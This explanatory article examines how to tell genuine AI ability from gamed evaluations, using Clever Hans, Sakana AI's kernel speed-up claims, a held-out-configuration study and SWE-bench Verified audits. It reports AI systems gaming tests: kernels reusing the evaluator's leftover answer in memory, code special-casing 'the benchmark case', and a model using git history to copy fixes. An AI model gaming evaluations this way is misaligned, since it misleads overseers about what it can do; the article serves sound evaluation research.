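# How to tell whether a striking AI result shows real ability or a gamed evaluation

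## What a striking AI result claims and how a score can mislead

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores its responses according to a rule. Developers use evaluations to compare models, governments use them to judge risk, and most public claims about progress in AI are based on them. These claims usually go beyond what the evaluation measured. For example, a company might report that its model answered 90% of a set of mathematics questions correctly, and the headline might be that AI can now reason like a mathematician.

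That headline combines three claims: the system got the score under the conditions the company described, it got the score by doing the task, and doing the task shows the wider ability, here mathematical reasoning. Any of these claims can be false. The company may have published the best of twenty runs. The model may have seen the questions and answers in its training data. Or it may have worked out every answer, but on questions too narrow to reveal much about its mathematical reasoning. People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for all three. For example, rerunning the same test can confirm the score but doesn't show how the system got it.

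Psychologists, who also measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, call the link between task and ability *construct validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined this link in 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. It describes such a test as a task and a metric that together stand in for a "phenomenon". In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these tests offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure, and just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

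*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) cites GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 experiment which showed that strong performance can fall when researchers make controlled changes to problems like those in GSM8K. A model that could do the reasoning should score about the same on either version. According to NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of evaluation bodies in nine countries and the European Union, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks evaluators to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity. Roughly, these mean that repeating the test gives the same score, that the score reflects what the test was built to measure, and that it carries over to real conditions.

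### The vocabulary of a test

A *benchmark*, such as GSM8K, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The *evaluator* is whatever determines whether a system has done a task. In a coding benchmark, it is usually a test program that runs the submitted code, but it can also be an answer key, another model, a voter or a human expert.

The *harness* is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory during a test. Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's Claude models read files and run commands, is a harness, and a score earned with it reflects both the model and the software. The *transcript* is the full record of what the model wrote and did. An evaluator should check more than the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight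 when the database holds no reservation.

*Contamination* means that the system had access to the answers, in training or during the test. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier attempts. *Evaluator gaming*, which many papers call reward hacking, means raising the score by exploiting the evaluator instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent asked to repair a program might write code that returns the right output only for the few inputs the test program checks. The two overlap because a system can exploit an evaluator by finding its answer key.

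The remaining terms describe how results are checked. A *held-out test* uses tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that NIST, the US standards agency, announced a programme of such tests in July 2026, using data on quantum science, genomics and public-safety video that developers cannot access. *Replication* means that someone other than those who made the claim repeats the measurement, for example by running the same model on the same benchmark and comparing the new score with the published one. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools and computing time. For example, an evaluator might reword a prompt over several runs because the model keeps refusing a harmless question. NAAIMES warns that too little elicitation hides abilities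 the model has, while too much can fit the procedure to the test.

The problem of misleading scores is much older than computers, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from early 2026, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

### Clever Hans

In 1904, people in Berlin were arguing about a horse named Hans. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Hans tapped out his answers with his right forefoot. He appeared to add and multiply, handle fractions, spell, name musical notes and know the calendar.

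People suspected a trick. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched the horse and his owner over two long sessions. They found no tricks and ruled out every kind of unintentional signal then known. The commission had asked only whether anyone was cheating, and its report recommended further investigation, but many readers took it to mean that Hans could think.

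Stumpf carried that out between 13 October and 29 November 1904, with his colleague Oskar Pfungst in charge of the experiments. Pfungst published his account in 1907, the year usually given for the work, and Pfungst (1911), *Clever Hans*, is the English version. If Hans could calculate, it should make no difference whether the person asking knew the answer. So the experimenters sometimes showed the horse a card that nobody else present could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. They alternated these trials with ordinary ones so that nobody could blame a failure on fatigue or a bad mood.

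| Problem | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

To find out what Hans needed from the people around him, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner, who this time knew the answer, stand either in view or out of it. Hans answered 89% of 56 problems correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. Pfungst counted another 11 trials separately because the observers could not tell whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, such doubtful trials had made up over a third of the total, and Hans got 72% of them right. Counting them as trials in which he saw nothing, as von Osten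 did, would have suggested that he hardly needed to see anyone.

The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they relaxed and their heads jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose to control the tapping. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until 20, Hans tapped 20. If he leaned forward to write a note, Hans started tapping without being asked a question.

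So many honest people missed this partly because the movements were tiny. In the laboratory, Pfungst played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number. All but two gave the same kind of signal, usually moving less than a millimetre, and hardly any noticed doing so. Pfungst himself had been signalling to Hans for some time before he noticed.

Testing the horse Clever Hans without his owner, von Osten, guarded against fraud by von Osten but not against unintentional cues from other people who knew the answers. Carl Georg Schillings, a zoologist and traveller, was a sceptic until Hans answered him with von Osten out of the way. But Schillings knew the answers too, and for months he cued the horse without suspecting it. Cues could get through even in stricter trials. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner did not know the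 answer, but his keeper, standing nearby, had known those four dates. Hans stopped succeeding when the dates were more remote.

Von Osten explained every failure by saying that the horse was stubborn or out of sorts. He also taught strictly in sequence and never asked about material he had not covered. Pfungst thought that asking for the logarithm of 1000 would have revealed that Hans was not working out the answers, because Hans would have answered correctly without having been taught logarithms.

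Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, argues that whoever knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. Beran wrote the article out of irritation at how many animal studies still broke that rule. In machine learning, the data can contain cues that give away the answer, even without a questioner. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, describes two examples. Liu and colleagues could identify Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of one set of recordings, and Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays without hurting the performance of certain COVID-19 classifiers.

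### What a pass is worth

The logic of Pfungst's design fits in a short calculation. Every number in it is illustrative.

Suppose a reviewer hears of a remarkable result and, before any check, puts the chance that it is genuine at 30%. Otherwise, the system is gaming the test. A genuine system passes the test 90% of the time, since even a capable system slips now and then. A gaming system passes 60% of the time. The system passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is genuine is now

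0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 39%.

So the reviewer has learned rather little. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be genuine and 270 of those would pass, but so would 420 of the 700 gaming systems. Now let a better test give gaming systems only a 5% chance:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 89%.

Genuine systems did no better on the second test than on the first, so the whole gain came from excluding more gaming systems. If every genuine system had passed the weak test, the share of passing systems that were genuine would only have risen from 39% to 42%. Hans's public performances were even weaker evidence, because a horse that could add and a horse that could read the questioner's head movements would both have got about nine answers in ten right. Another thousand performances would not have shown which one Hans was doing, but hiding the answer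 from the questioner showed it at once.

Repeating the 60% test has the same problem, because a system that passed by having the answer key will pass again, whoever runs the test. Replication protects against miscounting and lucky runs, but it protects against gaming only if the people repeating the measurement also remove the shortcut.

The starting figure of 30% is a judgement, and reviewers will disagree about it. Suppose one starts at 10% and another at 60%. A pass on the weak test moves them to 14% and 69%, slightly further apart. A pass on the better test instead moves them to 67% and 96%, so both now think the claim is probably true. The calculation also treats every system as either genuine or gaming, which is a simplification. A real system may do most of a benchmark properly and cheat on the rest, and then it is more useful to ask how much of the score remains once the cheating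 is excluded.

### Dismissing a real ability

A reviewer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat a shortcut as proof that the system lacks the ability. Finding a shortcut shows that the score was poor evidence, so the reviewer's estimate returns to somewhere near the initial 30%. It doesn't fall to zero, because a system that cheats on a task may also be able to do it. Pfungst could conclude that Hans was unable to add because he had also tested addition with the cue removed.

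A failed test can also mislead if the test is badly designed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that systems with the real ability pass only 20% of the time and systems gaming the test pass 5% of the time. A failure then lowers the reviewer's estimate that the ability is real only from 30% to about 27%, which is too small a change to justify a verdict. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe a similar problem in research on dogs. Researchers concluded from early studies that dogs lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of things they cannot see, because dogs failed a task in which an experimenter hid a reward using a movable container. Later work showed that the container distracted them, and several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have the ability. Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in language models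 that did poorly at arithmetic with large numbers. The models receive text in chunks, which can split a long number in unhelpful places, and their arithmetic improved greatly once researchers reduced that problem.

Faulty grading can also hide an ability. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the evaluator had marked 96.12 wrong because it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results involved chance, so nobody could have reproduced them exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. The harness alone can change scores greatly, as it did on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. According to Anthropic, a task that a leading model fails on every one of many attempts is more likely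 to be broken than too hard for the model.

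## Sakana AI's claimed hundredfold speed-up of GPU programs

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write faster programs for graphics processors. The company said these programs ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a software library for building AI models. Within days, outsiders showed that Sakana's test program passed code that should have failed.

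### Kernels and how KernelBench scores them

A graphics processor, or GPU, does thousands of small calculations at once. A *kernel* is a GPU program that carries out one step of a larger computation, such as multiplying two matrices. Programmers use the CUDA platform to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. Most PyTorch users never write a kernel, because each PyTorch operation calls one that specialists have already tuned.

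In PyTorch's ordinary mode, these kernels run one after another. Each reads its input from the GPU's memory and writes its output back, and these transfers often take longer than the arithmetic. *Fusion* saves time by combining several steps in one kernel, so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back. PyTorch's torch.compile tool does some of this automatically, but the best kernels still take experts a long time to write.

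*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) turned this work into a benchmark of 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. In each task, a model receives a reference program in PyTorch and the exact size of its input, and writes a replacement. The evaluator runs both programs on five random inputs, compares their outputs, and then times both. The speed-up is the reference program's time divided by the new program's time. The benchmark's main metric, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which a model's program is correct and has a speed-up greater than p. When the benchmark came out, the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

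This scoring has some weaknesses. Every input for a task has the same size, so a kernel can pass even if it works at no other size. The numerical check is also loose, with a permitted error of 0.01. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a later system, reduced that to 0.0001 and raised the number of timed runs from 10 to 128.

### What Sakana claimed

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, describe a search that starts from a working translation of the PyTorch code. Several language models propose four new kernels at a time, and the evaluator tests and times them. The system then prompts the models for better kernels, showing them up to five correct ones ordered from slowest to fastest. It sampled 40 kernels per operation, which took less than two hours and cost about $15 per operation.

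On 186 of the 250 tasks, the best kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. The median speed-up was 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x on all 250. The headlines came from the largest speed-ups. The report listed 57x for multiplying by a diagonal matrix and about 84x for each of two sequences built around 3D convolutions. On its project site, Sakana AI claimed up to 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices and up to 381x for instance normalization, which rescales data inside a network.

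METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already found problems in about 40 of KernelBench's tasks and filtered out trivial or abnormal ones for its own work. Lange and colleagues knew this but kept the full set to compare their results with KernelBench's. They wrote that they had checked their top kernels for accuracy and signs of exploitation.

### How the claim collapsed

Sakana published about 30,000 kernels with the report, so outsiders could rerun them. One user reran a kernel with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times, almost certainly the triangular one, and found it three times slower than PyTorch. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, reports the slowdown and quotes Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, who traced it to a subtle mistake in Sakana's code.

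Sakana's own report gave reason to doubt the hundredfold speed-up. Its other experiments on the triangular task produced speed-ups of about 0.4 to 4.4. The kernel that the search started from scored 0.36, meaning it took nearly three times as long as PyTorch.

Sakana has since amended its report, which credits a Twitter user called main_horse with helping to identify the fault. By 24 February the company had issued a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), conceding that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana added that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks, apologised, and promised a revision. The amended report refers to "a small percentage of cases" and still includes speed-ups of 50 or more in its abstract.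 David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, was more cautious. He said preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10% to 100%, or a speed-up of 1.1 to 2, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia article.

A memory exploit of this kind can work by reusing the evaluator's own answer. To check a kernel, the evaluator runs the reference program, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. When a program releases a block of memory, the software usually marks the block as free without erasing it. If the new kernel then requests memory for its output, it may receive the block that still holds the answer. A kernel that writes nothing there, or fills in only part of it, then passes because the evaluator is comparing the reference answer with itself. Such a kernel can also be extremely fast because it skips most of the work.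 The threefold slowdown presumably appeared when the user made the kernel do the whole calculation.

Sakana had seen something similar before the announcement, when it threw out some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. This can happen without any model intending it, because the search keeps whichever kernel scores best. If one kernel in forty happens to wrongly pass the check, the search keeps that one and shows it to the models as an example.

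An evaluator can prevent this by running the new kernel before the reference program, or by filling the output memory with junk first, so that the kernel has no answer to pick up. Pfungst's test with whispered numbers similarly kept the answer from everyone the horse could see. Researchers at Berkeley later used a program that solves none of the tasks to check whole benchmarks for weaknesses like this.

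### A check against the limits of the hardware

A reviewer could have doubted the largest claims without running any code. A kernel has to read its input and write its output, and the GPU's memory can move only so much data per second. That sets a minimum time:

minimum time = (bytes read + bytes written) / memory bandwidth

Sakana timed its kernels on Nvidia's H100, whose memory moves up to 3.35 TB per second. Suppose a kernel reads 1 GB and writes 1 GB. Moving those 2 GB takes at least 2 / 3,350 seconds, or about 0.6 milliseconds. If the existing program takes 0.8 milliseconds, no replacement can run more than about 1.3 times as fast (0.8 / 0.6). A speed-up of 150 would require the kernel to finish in about 0.005 milliseconds, moving 375 TB per second, which is more than 100 times what the memory can deliver.

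Matrix multiplication needs a different calculation because it usually spends more time on arithmetic than on memory traffic. An ordinary product of two N × N matrices takes N³ multiplications. If both matrices are lower triangular, with zeros above the diagonal, a kernel can skip the zeros and do only about N³/6, a sixfold saving. To reach a 147-fold speed-up, the new kernel would also have to do each remaining multiplication about 25 times faster than PyTorch. But PyTorch's matrix multiplication relies on highly optimized code, which Lange and colleagues cited as a reason they had trouble improving on it. The GPU's special units for fast matrix arithmetic at reduced precision could in principle supply part of the difference, but the report says that the models struggled to use them.

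The limit applies to the new kernel's running time, so it rules out a large speed-up only if the old program was already reasonably fast. If the old program in the 2 GB example took 80 milliseconds, a 130-fold speed-up would be possible. Fusing several steps into one kernel can also produce a real speed-up. Three separate steps that each read 1 GB and write 1 GB take at least 1.8 milliseconds, while a fused kernel that only reads the first input and writes the last output could take 0.6 milliseconds. The check works best with large amounts of data, because small inputs can stay in the GPU's faster on-chip memory between timed runs.

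Researchers now use such limits to guide kernel-writing agents and to help spot gamed kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) also compares its agents with Sakana's published kernels on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that Sakana's archive listed as correct. If it gamed the task or merely called PyTorch's own operations, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

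### What the revised paper kept

Sakana released the revision in September 2025. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that an updated system with newer models achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks. After the researchers removed the flawed tasks, the average was 1.49 times.

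The researchers removed 88 tasks, 19 of the 100 single operations and 69 of the 100 short sequences. The paper calls these tasks "contaminated", by which it means badly designed, not that their answers had leaked. The researchers removed tasks whose outputs were all close to zero or barely changed with the input, since a kernel could pass those without doing the calculation. But they flagged 74 of the 88 for having an inefficient or redundant reference program. The February report had showcased three of the removed tasks.

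| Task | Speed-up in the February report | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a diagonal matrix | 57 | The reference program does far more work than necessary |
| Transposed 3D convolution, mean, addition, softmax, tanh | 84 | The output doesn't depend on the input |
| 3D convolution, group normalization, mean | 85 | The output barely depends on the input |

The diagonal matrix example shows that an enormous speed-up can occur without a faulty correctness check. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix requires only multiplying each row of the other matrix by one number. The reference program runs a full matrix multiplication, in which almost all the multiplications are by zero. For a diagonal matrix with 1,000 rows, that is 1,000 times as many multiplications as necessary. A kernel that skips the unnecessary ones is correct and much faster than the reference, but a single line of well-written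 PyTorch is also correct and much faster.

In the second task, the flaw is in the softmax step, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Here the list has only one number, so its share is always 1, whatever the convolution before it produced. One kernel in the revised paper writes 1.0 at that point and gets a 124-fold speed-up. Its output is always correct, but the speed-up doesn't show whether the system can write a fast convolution.

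Lange and colleagues replaced the flawed tasks with a new benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings, times it in more than one way, and uses tasks from realistic networks, including an image classifier and a Llama language model. It also tests the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust a network's parameters. The system's kernels still ran faster than ordinary PyTorch on these tasks, by up to 2.5 times in the forward pass and by less in the backward pass. Sakana AI's project page of the same title now has the new abstract, which doesn't include a figure for the speed-up.

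Other groups have reported gains of similar size. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* reports kernels that were on average 1.56 times as fast as torch.compile on KernelBench's 100 single operations. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that AI-written kernels rarely beat automatic compilation when arithmetic was the bottleneck, but could beat uncompiled PyTorch when memory traffic was the bottleneck and fusing operations could reduce it. The hundredfold figures therefore greatly exaggerated a real ability.

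Even on robust-kbench, some speed-ups depended on the size of the input. When the researchers tested the kernels on input sizes that the search had not used, two of the simpler ones lost part of their advantage, but a kernel for a block of the image network ResNet kept its advantage.

### Gains that disappear on held-out configurations

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) on 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography, written for Apple's GPUs. In each round, a model saw the best kernel so far and detailed timing results, then proposed a replacement. The search kept the replacement only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final kernel once on a held-out configuration, which had a new input size, a new setting or differently distributed data.

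The searches produced 53 kernels that beat the starting program by at least 5% on the configurations used in the search. For 16 of them (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Ten of those ran slower than the starting program, two gave wrong results and four ran at about the same speed. The sample is small, so the true rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 44% if each kernel counts as an independent trial. All the measurements come from one type of chip.

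The most common cause was code that detected the tested configuration. In one cryptographic task, the parameter d was 2 in every configuration used in the search. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for that value, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slow general path for everything else. The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program during the search, but only 0.90 times as fast when d was 3. The task's instructions had forbidden hard-coding such values, but the kernel technically complied because it read d at run time and then chose the path.

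Gallego gives a mathematical reason to expect trouble when a search keeps reusing a few configurations. Suppose scores can vary over a range B, the search tests each kernel on N randomly chosen configurations, and the evaluator returns k bits of feedback in total. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, a kernel's true average score is no more than r below its measured score, where

r = B √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

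With ten rounds, three configurations, one bit of feedback per round (better or not) and β = 0.05, r is about 1.33B. That is more than the whole range of possible scores, so the guarantee is worthless. Reducing r to 0.1B would take about 530 configurations. Gallego's evaluator returned far more than one bit per round, which raises the number to about 67,000. A separate test after the search needs far fewer configurations.

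### Gaming, overfitting and bugs

Gallego's 30% includes failures other than cheating. Gallego attributed 11 of the 16 failures to kernels that handled the tested configurations well but were slow or wrong on others. Another three came from ordinary overfitting, in which a kernel uses a general method that happens to suit the test data. For example, one of Gemini's kernels sorted numbers into buckets. It was 6.87 times as fast as the starting program when the numbers were spread evenly but only 1.02 times as fast when most of them fell into a few buckets, though it did the task properly in both cases.

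The remaining two failures were harmless. In one, a wave simulation, the starting program and the new kernel both ran at 97% of the hardware's limit on the held-out size, so there was little room for improvement.

The 30% figure also omits some gaming. The instructions for three tasks mistakenly revealed the held-out configuration, and four kernels included a special path for it and passed. Adding these to the 11 gives 15 of the 53 gains, or 28%, though the line between gaming and overfitting is not sharp. One of the 11 had no special path. Opus 4.7 had rewritten a shared routine, which made the tested configuration twice as fast and the held-out one three times slower, and the model's reasoning never mentioned the held-out configuration.

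Gallego then removed the leaked details and ran the three tasks again, and all four special paths disappeared. In one of these tasks, GPT-5.5's held-out speed-up fell from 2.31 to 0.68. But a model can still guess the held-out value if it comes from a short public list, such as the standard sizes in cryptography. Unusual input sizes worked better. Two of the tests caught special paths only because they used sizes of 192 and 1,536, while the models had prepared for powers of two.

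A held-out test of a speed-up has to measure speed as well as correctness. Eight of the nine kernels that Gallego classed as unevenly tuned gave correct results on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the starting program, so they would have passed a test that checked only correctness. The chipmaker AMD has built held-out testing into its tools. Its *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* explains how to run the original and optimized kernels on the same new input sizes to show whether the optimization introduced a fault or the original already had it.

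Different measurement bugs need different checks. Wafer, a company that works on AI-written kernels, describes a kernel that could overflow the GPU's small shared memory without an error message. The kernel then read whatever data was at the wrong address, so its output changed from run to run. Wafer now compares repeated outputs bit by bit and rejects any kernel whose results differ. But this check could miss an exploit like Sakana's, because a kernel that picks up the same leftover answer each time gives identical results.

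## SWE-bench Verified and its flawed tests and leaked solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from the history of open-source Python projects. From its release in August 2024 until early 2026, it was the standard measure of how well AI systems write software. Each task has its own tests, whereas Sakana checked every kernel with one test program. Auditors have found some tests that reject correct solutions and others that accept wrong ones. The answers to all 500 tasks are also public.

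### How a bug report becomes a task

Django, a toolkit for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. Its username check used a search pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. Someone reported the bug on GitHub, which hosts Django's code, and the developers replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

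SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which the 500 tasks come, turns an episode like this into a task with four parts:

- The *repository* is the project's complete code as it stood just before the fix.
- The *issue* is the text of the bug report.
- The *hidden tests* are short programs that check the code's behaviour. Some came with the developers' fix and others were already in the project.
- The *gold patch* is the developers' own fix, a list of lines to remove and lines to add.

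The model gets the repository and the issue, which is what a developer on the project would see, according to the research group Epoch AI. It explores the code and submits a patch. The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the Django bug, such a test could submit a username ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it. Pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and must still pass, which catches a patch that rejects every username. The model solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it solves. The harness never compares the model's patch with the gold patch, so in principle a model can fix the bug in its own way.

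SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 projects, but some of the tests were unfair and some of the bug reports were too vague. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Many earlier coding benchmarks had only required a model to write a single function. The SWE-bench Verified tasks were real work on large codebases, and a computer could grade them. They also left room for improvement, since the leading system solved 55% of them in December 2024. AI companies soon reported the score with every major release.

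### OpenAI's audit of the tests

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, addressed whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

OpenAI examined the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

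| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which insist on one way of writing the fix | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check for behaviour the task description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a narrow test. The developers put part of their fix in a new function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. The bug report doesn't mention the function, so a model that fixes the bug without creating a function of that name fails. A task from the algebra library SymPy has a wide test. The developers' fix dealt with three bug reports, and the tests cover all three, but the model is given only one.

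Both flaws make tests reject correct work, which lowers scores. The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks that o3 had trouble with, and those flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks may have flaws too, but probably of a different kind. Since o3 solved them consistently, their tests can't be rejecting every correct fix, though they may be accepting wrong ones. Because OpenAI chose tasks this way, its audit was bound to miss most tests that are too easy to pass.

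The audit also implies a rough ceiling on legitimate scores. If no correct fix could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the leading models were already close to that. A model can sometimes exceed it by guessing the name that a test expects, but a reviewer who sees a score of 95% should ask how the model met requirements it wasn't given.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

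The year before, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had looked for the opposite fault, tests that accept incorrect patches. The researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests, then ran them on the gold patch and the AI-written patches that the benchmark had accepted. When an AI-written patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

In one task, a curve-fitting function in the charting library seaborn must handle missing data. The original test used data with values missing from both x and y. IBM's coding agent removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then differed in length. Its patch passed the test but failed on data with a value missing only from x.

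Yu and colleagues found such weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Of the 584 patches the benchmark had accepted for those tasks, 92 were wrong. The program that reads the test results could also record the wrong name and lose track of a test when the test's name and result were on different lines of the log. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches, and fixing both the weak tests and the program exposed 169 in total.

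These flaws raise scores only slightly. The 169 wrong patches average fewer than four for each of the 45 agents in the study, or about three-quarters of a percentage point. Eleven agents still changed rank because many scores were close together. Amazon's agent had been first with 55.0% and devlo's second with 54.2%, but Amazon's lost seven patches and devlo's lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%. The true number of wrong patches is probably higher, because the method works only on tasks that at least one agent had passed, and it finds a weak test only if GPT-4o happens to write a test for the missing case.

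### Fixes that models remember

The gold patches are in public repositories, along with discussions and release notes, and AI companies train their models on such material. Having memorised the developers' fix especially helps a model on tasks with narrow tests, because it can reproduce the name that the tests require. A model that works out a correct fix by itself may use a different name and fail.

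OpenAI first noticed this in its own models, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, Django's tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and placed it around Django 4.1 or 4.2. Django introduced it in version 4.1, according to its release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months, although GPT-5.2 may have passed some of them by guessing well.

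To check more widely for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could reword its questions or write the opening words of the other model's reply. It also had the gold patch, so it might give away the answer, as Clever Hans's questioner did. OpenAI therefore used a separate model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the published examples, which vary in strength as evidence.

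The most convincing evidence of leaked solutions comes from Gemini 3 Flash. Given only the identifier of the Django username task, the model described the bug, gave the search pattern before and after the fix, and placed both changes on the right lines. The identifier consists of the project's name and a number, so the model could not have worked out these details through programming skill.

GPT-5.2 received more information: the identifier of another Django task and a fragment of the bug report, about a database query that ran when the username was missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the same new condition as the developers, which makes the method stop early if either the username or the password is missing. The fragment hadn't mentioned the password, but a competent programmer might well have added that check, and GPT-5.2 put the change on the wrong line.

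Given the identifier of a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, and a short description of the change, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, along with the four lines beneath it. OpenAI describes those four lines as the change that the fix introduced, but the benchmark's reference solution deletes them. Because they were in Astropy before the fix, Opus could have learned them from any older copy, and a model doing the task would have had them in the repository. The quotation shows that Opus had memorised some of Astropy's code, but it is weaker evidence that Opus knew the answer than quoting the fix itself would have been.

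OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so nobody can subtract the effect of memory from a score. Recall under determined questioning also doesn't show that a model relied on memory in an ordinary test. The best evidence of such reliance is GPT-5.2's reasoning about `edit_only`, which it wrote while solving the task.

### IQuest-Coder-V1 and the repository's history

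A model doesn't need to remember a fix if it can look it up. The developer IQuest claimed that IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, higher than Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%.

Programmers keep a project's code in Git, which stores every past change, or commit, alongside the current files. A SWE-bench task should include only the commits from before the fix. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, says IQuest tested it in outdated copies of the benchmark's environment, which still contained later commits. Machine Herald (2026), summarising an account by researchers at Berkeley, reports that in 24.4% of its runs the model used `git log`, a command that lists a project's commits, to find and copy the fix. IQuest repeated the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

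If IQuest ran each task once, the model copied the fix on 122 tasks, but the correction lowered the number it passed by only 26, from 407 to 381. Apparently, the model could have passed most of those 122 tasks without copying. Subtracting the 24.4% copying rate from the original score would therefore have given 57%, which is 19 points too low.

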